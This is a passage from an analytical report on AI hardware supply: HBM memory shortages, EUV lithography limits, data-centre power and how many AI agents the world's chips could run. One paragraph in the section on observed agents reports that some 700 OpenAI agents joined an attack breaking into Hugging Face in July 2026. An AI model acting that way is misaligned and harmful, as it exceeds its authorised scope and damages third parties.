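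The room to divert processor wafers has probably shrunk since then. The share of 10% to 12% comes from Epoch AI's accounts, which end in 2025, when most AI chips used the older 5-nanometre generation of wafers. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre generation, which may explain why Patel thought in March 2026 that phones and PCs had almost no capacity left to give up. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 of these wafers and that American data centres will add about 20 gigawatts of chips in 2026. If all of those were Rubin chips, they would take 1.1 million wafers. Epoch AI estimates that world output in the last quarter of 2025 was equivalent to 1.8 million a year, so AI would need over 60% of it. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together, and it would have to give up a lot of them.

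### The memory shortage in late 2026

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 because the most advanced processes are difficult and factories take time to build, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). A year earlier, the company had expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025).

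The Russian technology site CNews reports in *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) that Samsung has allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Samsung expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028. Jaejoong Kim, who runs Samsung's memory sales, said the next two generations of HBM will have larger dies and more metal layers, so each stack will take up more of a factory's capacity. Samsung has increased its investment but doesn't expect this to raise its output.

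Micron had already sold all of its 2025 HBM. According to Patel, Micron bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips because memory companies had built hardly any new ones. The memory companies lost money in 2023 and started building again only after prices rose, so he expects new factories to increase supply substantially from late 2027 or 2028.

It is unclear how much of the future output is still available. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029, but also that its signed long-term contracts, with 14 customers and usually for five years, cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. "Sold out" may include less binding commitments. Samsung's long-term contracts cover 60% to 70% of its capacity. A developer willing to pay more could probably still get some of the remaining capacity.

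Memory makers benefit from predicting shortages, since worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Their profits are better evidence of a shortage than their predictions. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%. A manufacturer could hardly keep such a margin if its customers could buy elsewhere.

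The market research firm TrendForce also expects prices to keep rising through 2027. In May 2026, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* forecast that revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, would quadruple in 2026. Most of the increase has to come from higher prices, because factories can't make four times as much memory in a year.

The shortage of ordinary memory affects agents too. Servers use ordinary memory to store the caches of waiting agents and to run the tools that agents call. TrendForce notes that AI servers used to have one ordinary processor for every eight accelerators but are moving to one for every four or fewer, and each processor needs its own memory. When memory makers use more of their wafers for HBM, they have fewer left for ordinary memory.

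Some signs suggest the shortage could ease sooner. SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year, which Ganglani attributes partly to fears that slow data-centre construction will hold back spending on AI. If buildings are late, chips and memory will pile up. Memory shares also fell after the Chinese manufacturer CXMT announced a more compact memory cell, according to 聯合新聞網. The whole industry is working towards this design, which shrinks a cell from six units of area to four and could fit up to 50% more memory on a wafer. It is unclear how soon anyone can mass-produce it.

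### Running slow agents on ordinary memory

Patel's interviewer suggested building accelerators with ordinary memory, accepting slower agents in exchange for far more capacity per chip. By Patel's figures, one stack of HBM4 delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory attached to the same length of the chip's edge delivers at most 128 gigabytes per second, about a twentieth as much. An agent that generates 35 tokens per second with HBM would generate fewer than two with ordinary memory.

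Patel's main objection is that nobody would buy such a service. He estimates that Anthropic could run its Opus model at half speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price on the chips it already has, but the company doesn't offer this. The objection applies to companies that sell AI to impatient customers. Someone who wanted as many copies as possible, regardless of speed, might still find ordinary memory useful, although it is also scarce.

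The fall in consumer demand has so far freed less memory than Patel predicted. He thought smartphone sales might fall 27% in 2026, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. Samsung's analysts expect a fall of more than 10%, according to CNews.

### Lithography machines as the limit by 2030

Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029, the supply of EUV machines will limit AI more than anything else. He starts from the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips: 55,000 of the 3-nanometre generation, 6,000 of the 5-nanometre generation and 170,000 for memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages

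75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 590,000 passes per year,

so a gigawatt of chips keeps about 3.5 machines busy for a year.

Chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to around 700. If all 700 or so made AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth per year.

That is ten times the 20 gigawatts that American data centres are adding in 2026. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, making the chips for those 20 gigawatts takes about 70 machines, a quarter of the existing fleet. Patel names clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, as the main constraint in 2026 and 2027. He expects EUV machines to become the main constraint after that because AI companies want so much capacity. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, and Elon Musk of 100 gigawatts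 a year. If Anthropic and Google each need as much as Altman, as Patel believes, the four together would add about 250 gigawatts a year, not counting the EUV capacity needed for phone chips.

ASML's plans have since become more ambitious than Patel assumed. The company shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and can make about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. That would bring it to about 110 machines a year, a level Patel did not expect until around 2030. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected even this to leave customers short and was looking for ways to make more in 2028.

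Patel's conclusion changes little whether ASML's output stays flat or grows after 2028. If it stays at 110 machines a year, chipmakers will have about 755 by the end of 2030, enough for 215 gigawatts per year on his arithmetic. If it keeps growing by 30% a year, they will have about 865, enough for 250 gigawatts.

Patel's figure for the speed of the machines matters more. He assumes 75 wafers an hour, but ASML's current model can process 230 and its successor, due in early 2027, can process 260, according to Tom's Hardware. Some reduction makes sense because rated speeds are a best case and many installed machines are older. But if the average machine reached half the current model's rating, 700 machines could make enough chips each year for just over 300 gigawatts. Chipmakers can also buy upgrades for their existing machines, and demand for these was strong enough to push ASML's service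 revenue well above its forecast. Patel said he left such improvements out for simplicity.

Older factories offer another way around the limit. China makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and Patel's interviewer proposed doing the same elsewhere. Patel replied that older processes fit less computing onto each chip, so a model has to run on more chips and loses time exchanging data between them. As an example, he cited a twentyfold gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips at 100 tokens per second, although their calculation speeds differ much less. Such gaps shrink when each agent runs more slowly, so older factories may be more useful for running many slow agents than his example suggests, though their chips would still need HBM.

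Lithography therefore looks like a plausible limit around 2030 if AI companies carry out their largest plans, but the 200-gigawatt ceiling could easily be too low by half.

### Where manufacturers can add chips

One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processor dies and, according to Epoch AI, essentially controls CoWoS packaging. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. If a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, existing copies would keep running, but the world could add very few accelerators.

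Inventories would make up for lost production only briefly. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held finished and part-finished products valued at $17.6 billion at cost. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this to AI chips and other GPUs. That is about as much as Nvidia spent on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025. Half the inventory was part-finished, and many of those chips would still have needed packaging in TSMC's factories.

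New factories will do little to spread production to more countries in the next few years. Taiwan and South Korea received 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, while the United States received 13%, according to Tom's Hardware. China received 23%, but export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, though not many, since ASML took five to seven years to reach mass production after it had a working machine.

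Controls on chips and memory have mostly changed who gets them. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone, enough for 1.75 million Huawei Ascend 910B chips at four stacks each. Buyers other than the four American designers received about a third of HBM in 2024 but only a tenth in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of that drop to the controls, which left more memory for Nvidia.

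Export controls sometimes leave finished chips unused. In April 2025, new rules did this to 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, a model designed for China. At the end of the year, Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock, probably to sell to Chinese customers once it had permission. If an H200 serves an eighth as many agents as a GB300, those H200s could have run 90,000 to 440,000 frontier agents.

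### How many agents one more year of memory could support

HBM makers don't publish their output in gigabytes, so an estimate of how many agents a year's HBM could support has to start from its dollar value. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 HBM market at $35 billion and the cost of an H200's components at $3,480. If memory makes up 60% of that cost, as it did for AI chips overall, the H200's 141 GB cost about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, $35 billion would buy 2.4 billion GB, enough for about 8 million GB300s.

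Li and Bye's projection of HBM shipments is higher for later years, implying a total of about 9.5 billion GB for 2025 through 2027. Starting from 2.4 billion GB in 2025, output would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach that total, with 4 billion GB produced in 2027. Growth of 30% seems low while manufacturers are switching ordinary memory lines to HBM, so the table also includes a case with 50% growth.

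| One year of HBM | GB300-equivalents | Frontier agents, at 1 to 5 per chip | Kimi K2.6 agents, at 11 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as in 2025 | 8 million | 8 to 40 million | 90 million |
| 2027, if output grows 30% a year | 14 million | 14 to 70 million | 150 million |
| 2027, if output grows 50% a year | 18 million | 18 to 90 million | 200 million |

The last column assumes contexts of 128,000 tokens and 35 tokens per second. Like the earlier totals for 2025 through 2027, every row assumes that all the memory goes into chips as good as the GB300 and that all of them run agents, so the real numbers would be lower. But HBM4 is faster than the memory in a GB300, and each gigabyte of it should support more agents, because bandwidth ran out long before space did in the earlier example of a rack serving Kimi K2.6.

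The 14 million GB300s in the middle row are also far below the lithography limit. At about 2.2 kilowatts each, they would draw 31 gigawatts, less than a sixth of Patel's ceiling for 2030.

### How long a doubling of orders would take to arrive

If buyers doubled their orders for accelerators in late 2026 and factories had spare capacity, the extra chips would start to ship about four months later. But the four large designers already use about 90% of all HBM, so buying the rest would raise their production by only about a tenth.

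The next fastest way is to make HBM instead of ordinary memory. TrendForce's forecast implies DRAM sales of about $154 billion in 2025, of which $35 billion was HBM. Patel puts the pre-shortage price of phone memory at $3 to $4 per gigabyte, so the remaining $119 billion would have bought 30 to 40 billion GB. Doubling HBM output would mean making another 2.4 billion GB, and each gigabyte takes three to four times the wafer area of ordinary memory. Manufacturers would therefore have to make between a fifth and a third less ordinary memory.

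Manufacturers might manage this in about a year. HBM sales nearly doubled in 2025, although part of the increase came from a shift to more expensive types, and TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity that year. But manufacturers would have to refit production lines and get out of contracts with makers of phones, cars and servers.

Without that diversion, the doubling would require new factories. A factory started in late 2026 would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029. EUV machines ordered at the same time should arrive during construction if ASML keeps to its plans. The factory's first chips would ship about four months after it is ready, so the extra accelerators would reach customers between early 2029 and early 2030.

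## Records of data-centre construction and power supply

Companies have recently taken 1 to 3.5 years to build a one-gigawatt data centre, and most of the sites due to reach that capacity in 2026 were late. A one-gigawatt site filled with GB300s could run about 350,000 to 20 million agents, depending mostly on the model.

### From bare land to running chips

A developer first needs land, preferably near a gas pipeline or a high-capacity power line, and permits for the building, its water use and the exhaust from any generators. Electricity can come from the grid or from on-site generators. Transformers reduce the voltage to a level the equipment can use, and chillers or cooling towers remove the heat. Technicians then install and connect the racks of chips.

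| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre, from the start of construction | 1 to 2 years |
| Very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Buying a large number of chips | About 6 months |
| From a finished roof to first operation | About 5 months |
| From first operation to 1 gigawatt | 8 to 13 months |

The first three rows are estimates by Epoch AI. The fourth is the 150 days Epoch AI allows for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before it counts the site as operational. The last row is based on three sites described below.

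Many of these steps can overlap. A developer can order chips, transformers and generators while crews are still clearing the land, so the slowest item determines the opening date. That is often the power supply, since large transformers can take two years or more to arrive and a new long-distance transmission line can take a decade. The first buildings can also run models while later ones go up. At the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, chips with the combined computing power of 300,000 H100s were running in June 2025, about nine months before the site reached a gigawatt.

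Developers can build data centres much faster if they accept a simpler design. neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that Meta's first five buildings at New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years each. Meta then began putting up five large tents there and expected to finish them within a year. The satellite-monitoring company SynMax tracked 138 American projects due in 2025 and likewise concluded that building time depends more on the construction method than on the company.

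### Planned and actual dates

Epoch AI tracks construction through permits, company statements and satellite images. Its *Methodology* describes how to recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Images are a useful check on permits and company publications, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes as not reliable enough on their own.

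Power figures for data centres refer either to IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. Its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They are most reliable when Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips and doesn't have to infer the power from the size of the cooling equipment.

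New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre in operation by IT power in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had less power, at 946 megawatts, but more computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2's chips were equal to 1.11 million H100s, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips.

A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had listed five sites likely to pass one gigawatt of facility power in 2026. Comparing that list with later records gives:

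| Site | Expected to reach 1 gigawatt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | Reached around late March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Reached after early April, probably in July |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 760 to 890 megawatts in November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Under about 660 megawatts in November |
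| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | Reached between late May and early November |

The dates in the last column are estimates based on computing capacity, which Epoch AI recorded site by site until June 2026. New Carlisle, for example, has about 790 H100e for each megawatt of IT power. In late March it had 690,000 H100e. At that ratio, they need 875 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,050 megawatts with cooling. Colossus 2 had half its present capacity in early April, so its facility power was about 670 megawatts. Epoch AI expected the other half in July.

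Colossus 2 therefore probably took about 16 months to reach a gigawatt instead of the 12 its owner had planned. That is still near the fast end of the range for the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, which was 1 to 3.6 years, though this range included expected completion dates.

The figures for Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus are harder to interpret. Epoch AI had expected Fairwater Atlanta to barely reach a gigawatt, so the shortfall could be an error in the estimate. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100e and would have a million by October. In November, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed chips, so Epoch AI probably lowered its estimate or changed what it counts as part of the site.

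Other projects have also been delayed. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027, but it now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028. The first phase opened in about April 2026, roughly a month late. Epoch AI expected the QTS Cedar Rapids site in Iowa to open in mid-November 2026 with 990,000 H100e, but the site was not on the list of the five largest sites later that month.

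The 1.4-gigawatt campus announced for Shackelford County, Texas, had a target of late 2026. SynMax called this ambitious because satellite images had not yet shown any land clearing and many permits and contracts were unconfirmed. A site that appears to be the same one was still empty in April 2026. At that time, Epoch AI expected it to open in January 2027 with 310,000 H100e, which would need only about a fifth of the planned power.

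Satellite images and permits can show when a delay occurred but seldom why. A finished building might have no chips because it lacks a transformer, a permit or a cooling system, or because the chips themselves have not arrived. The delays above are therefore weak evidence about which input ran short.

### Whether power is the binding constraint

Analysts disagree about whether electricity will limit AI more than chips do. Those who think it will point to long queues for grid connections, backlogs at gas turbine makers and a pause on approvals in Texas. Texas has 14 of the 96 sites Epoch AI tracks, twice as many as any other state, so a long pause there would matter. It would mostly affect sites due to open in a year or more, since those opening sooner presumably already have approval.

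Patel expects that power won't be a problem in the United States because buyers can pay for alternatives to an ordinary grid connection. They can install gas turbines or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without a turbine, and add batteries to cover short peaks. They can also offer to use less power during the few hours a year when the grid is under strain, so that the utility doesn't have to build extra power plants for them. AI agents suit this last arrangement well because an operator can pause many of them and store their caches until the strain passes.

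The costs support Patel's argument. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant to power a one-gigawatt data centre, which itself costs around $30 billion. Patel's interviewer put the yearly cost of renting a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion. If a gas plant lets a site open four months earlier, the extra rent roughly pays for the plant, not counting fuel. Even at three times the price, the plant would cost only about a year's rent.

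TechSpot reports that the owner of Colossus 2 put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and also installed batteries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's Hyperion also use gas power, which is fairly cheap, available all day and relatively quick to build. Stargate will probably draw more electricity later from the Texas grid, which has abundant wind power.

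A company that pays extra for a turbine gets it ahead of other buyers, but the factory doesn't make more turbines that year. Power will therefore limit the total number of agents unless manufacturers expand production or fuel cells, batteries and flexible demand provide many gigawatts. Colossus 2 shows that one determined company can get around the grid, but not that twenty could do so in the same year.

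Buyers also cannot raise their spending forever. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a June 2026 analysis that found investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A later analysis of Anthropic concluded that financing was still unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Grid queues are weak evidence of demand because they count requests, and a developer can request connections in several places before choosing one. SynMax found that many newly announced projects showed no physical progress, and that projects on the East Coast looked more speculative than those in the South. A queue of 100 gigawatts may therefore represent far less real demand.

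Completed sites are also poor evidence, but in the opposite direction, because they make the industry's record look better than it is. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only once construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished, so its data leave out most projects that never got a power connection.

Memory prices seem more informative. If power had been the main limit in 2026, chips would have piled up in warehouses, and buyers would have had less reason to pay the high memory prices that gave SK Hynix an 80% margin. Memory was therefore probably scarcer than power for most of the year. This could change quickly, because companies order chips months before a site is ready, and the sites they are buying for might be late.

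According to Epoch AI (2025), 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid, 2.5% of China's and 90% of Britain's. China thus has much more room for new data centres than the United States, but its developers have limited access to advanced chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a single campus could have between 1 and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and considered power one of the main limits on training larger models. At the time, the largest data centre had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. The New Carlisle campus passed 1 gigawatt, the lower end of the forecast, in 2026.

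The upper end may also come before 2030. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continued, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts of facility power in mid-2028. Current plans imply slower growth. The largest site under construction, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling. At that pace, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts around mid-2029. However, a developer that starts a larger site in 2027 could finish part of it in time to beat those plans.

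Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so each megawatt at the largest sites supports about 40% more computing capacity each year.

Forecasts for the whole electricity system are lower than the chip industry's plans would require. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That increase equals a constant 60 gigawatts across all kinds of data centre. The 33 million GB300s implied by memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 would need 73 gigawatts of IT power, or about 95 with cooling. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically average 60% to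 80% of their power capacity, so these chips would draw an average of 57 to 76 gigawatts.

The two forecasts conflict. If memory makers ship as much as Li and Bye expect and operators switch on all the resulting chips by 2028, AI alone would use up roughly the whole increase that the IEA expected by 2030. The IEA made its projection before most of the construction described here, so it may well be too low. Otherwise, operators will switch on many of the chips late.

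PJM, which runs the American grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, forecast in January 2025 that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts by 2030, and attributed 30 of them to data centres. For comparison, the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had 19.6 gigawatts of facility power in total. Such forecasts, like grid queues, depend partly on what developers tell utilities they will build.

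According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts that its capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. SynMax estimated that all American data-centre additions in 2025 came to about 11 gigawatts, so OpenAI's growth alone would require most of a year's construction at that pace. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued growth in AI computing to 2030 as feasible, but lists the supply of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might slow down.

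### How many agents a gigawatt can run

AA-AgentPerf's figure of 61,400 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per megawatt includes only the power drawn by the chips and their high-bandwidth memory, which was about 0.94 kilowatts per GB300. The whole data centre needs about three times as much power.

A data centre has to provide about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip once the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment are included. This lowers the count to about 26,000 agents per megawatt of IT power. Dividing by 1.3 for cooling and losses gives about 20,000 agents per megawatt of facility power, or 18,500 to 21,600 with the range of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI uses.

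Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 1.11 million H100s. If all its chips are GB200s and GB300s, it has about 440,000 of them, or 2.15 kilowatts per chip, which is close to the figure of 2.2 kilowatts.

The number of agents also depends on how fast each one runs. An NVIDIA table gives a target of 30 tokens per second for the 61,400 agents. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second in both cases, so the figures are consistent. At the lower speed, a gigawatt of facility power would run about 30 million agents instead of 20 million.

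The power the world adds in a year can be estimated from the 96 tracked sites, which have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. In September, the 86 sites then on the list had about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the share is still similar and other sites use similar chips, the world total is about 34 gigawatts. The total calculation speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If each megawatt supported 40% more calculation speed than a year earlier, as at the largest sites, power grew about 1.8-fold, or by some 15 gigawatts. That could power 7 million GB300s, close to the 8 million that the HBM made in 2025 could have supplied.

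| Model and workload | Agents per GB300 | 1 gigawatt of facility power | One year's additions worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low estimate | 1 | 350,000 | 7 million |
| Frontier models, high estimate | 5 | 1.7 million | 35 million |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token contexts, 35 tokens per second | 11 | 3.8 million | 77 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in AA-AgentPerf, 30 tokens per second | 57.5 | 20 million | 400 million |

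As in the earlier tables, every figure assumes that all the chips are GB300s and that all of them run agents. Patel forecasts 20 gigawatts for 2026 in the United States alone, which would raise the figures in the last column by about a third. That forecast looks high next to the estimate of 15 gigawatts for the whole world, although the estimate could easily be wrong by a third and covers a slightly different year.

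The table gives the number of agents at full load. Data centres use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average because of maintenance and idle time, so the number running in a typical hour would probably be lower. Some of the unused capacity is a reserve for moments when many chips reach their maximum power at once. An operator that slowed its chips at those moments could install more of them on the same power connection.

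A site that can't get more power can still run more agents if its owner replaces old chips with newer ones. A gigawatt of facility power is enough for about 530,000 H200s or 350,000 GB300s. If a GB300 serves eight times as many agents as an H200, replacing the H200s would multiply the number of agents by about five. The owner would also have to install the liquid cooling that the new racks need.

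The next replacement may bring a smaller gain. By Li's index, a Vera Rubin chip serves 2.2 times as many agents as a GB300, but it also draws more power (about 3.2 kilowatts in Nvidia's MLPerf submission), so the gain per megawatt would be only about 1.5-fold. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured a much larger gain of 5.4-fold per megawatt over the GB200, running DeepSeek-R1 on engineering samples, and expect further improvement as the software matures. Replacement chips need memory from the same few manufacturers as chips for new sites, so upgrading old sites leaves fewer chips for new ones.

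## Agents observed in operation

Developers have disclosed running far fewer agents than their hardware could hold. Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, while the chips it was already using at the end of 2025 could probably have run several hundred thousand. Token counts also suggest that the world has spare capacity. Customers have still run into usage limits and outages, because a company can run short of chips at its current prices long before the world does.

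### Counts from inside AI companies

The figure of 30,000 comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these agents were doing research and engineering. The count excludes customers' agents and any agents running on Anthropic's other internal platforms.

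At the end of 2025, Anthropic used chips equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s. If those chips could serve as many frontier agents per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's, they could have run 350,000 to 1.8 million agents at once. The 30,000 agents would then have used between 2% and 9% of the fleet, and probably a smaller share by August, since the fleet had grown.

These agents also seem to act rarely. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. In AA-AgentPerf, an agent that writes 20 tokens per second acts about every nine seconds. Anthropic's agents may reason for longer before they act, or may spend most of their time waiting for tests and experiments to finish.

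In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 1,200 agents were involved in the incident and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was running all of these agents itself.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days after one of its engineers asked it to design a prototype operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If 1,000 ran the whole time, they worked a total of 192,000 hours, about as many as 92 full-time employees work in a year.

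| Group of agents | Number | GB300s needed, at 1 to 5 agents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents on the operating-system project | Over 1,000 | 200 to 1,000 |
| OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident | About 1,200 | 240 to 1,200 |
| Anthropic's most-used internal platform | About 30,000 | 6,000 to 30,000 |

Even 30,000 GB300s would need only about 66 megawatts of IT power, around 6% of New Carlisle's. Thirty engineers with projects like the operating system would double the number of agents on Anthropic's platform, so these counts could rise quickly without new data centres.

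Customers' agents are harder to count because many of them run in short bursts. In data up to January 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before returning to the user, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A million such users would have about 120,000 sessions open at once on average, but many of those sessions would be waiting for the user to read or type. Subagents would increase the number of agents running, since one session can start several.

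### What token counts imply

Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes input tokens, and estimates that about 130 million tokens per second were output. If each copy wrote 35 tokens per second, that would be 3.7 million copies writing at once. Most of them were probably answering searches rather than working as agents.

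Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that worldwide traffic is 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. With the same mix of input and output, this is about 16 million copies writing at once. The Blackwell racks installed by the end of 2025 could serve 570 million copies with requests of that shape, so worldwide traffic would have used about 3% of their capacity, or about 8% if every request had 128,000 tokens of input.

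The real share must be higher. Developers use around half of their chips for research and training, and a token from a frontier model may cost four times as much to produce as one from Kimi K2.6. Correcting for both raises the share from 3% to 24%. Demand is higher still at busy times of day. But Google probably answers most searches with much smaller models, which would lower the share.

Demand may also be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI found that Google's tokens and the worldwide total were both growing about tenfold a year, while it estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold. If traffic already uses 24% of the usable capacity, it would use all of it in about 16 months at those rates.

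Growth in Google's token traffic appears to have slowed. The company processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, and 1.2 billion per second is about 3.2 quadrillion per month. If the later figure dates from about May 2026, when Epoch AI cited it, traffic grew 3.2-fold in ten months, or about fourfold a year, which is only a little faster than supply. The slowdown doesn't show that agent traffic is growing slowly, because search summaries could easily make up most of Google's total.

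Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At these rates, the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

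The upper figure would require every engineer to reach a spending limit and run eight copies day and night, each writing 35 tokens per second. The lower figure is based on actual use, so it is the better guide to demand in 2026, although Meta's staff probably use AI more than most.

### Why agents' token counts look so large

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the platform and people used 1.4 trillion, according to OpenRouter data reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agents' use had overtaken people's in February, and over the next six months it grew 14-fold while people's grew 2.8-fold.

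But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. Agents resend their history with every request, and the platform counts all of it as input. An agent that makes 50 requests with a 100,000-token history therefore adds 5 million tokens to the count, though the model has to process most of that text only once. Without the cached tokens, the agents' total falls to at most 1.1 trillion, less than the people's total, which probably includes some cached tokens too.

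The total is therefore a poor guide to how many agents were running. Meta's 60 trillion tokens correspond to about 25,000 agents writing constantly at 35 tokens per second, under Epoch AI's assumption of 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output. The estimate falls to 2,000 agents if it is based on the median AgentX request, which has far more input and less output.

The token count greatly overstates how much calculation agents need. It is a less misleading measure of memory, because cached tokens still take up memory and bandwidth, but it counts the same stored history once per request.

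OpenRouter's data have other weaknesses. The company classifies customers' access keys as agentic, human or mixed, using signals such as the rate of tool calls and the gaps between requests. The mixed group grew 4.7-fold, and Tom's Hardware notes that the agents' lead could change depending on how much of that traffic comes from agents. The data cover one platform, and the chart comes from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenRouter.

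### Limits, outages and prices

Anthropic showed the clearest signs of a shortage of computing capacity in the first half of 2026. It reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages and at least three occasions when Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code worse while trying to free up capacity, once for more than a month.

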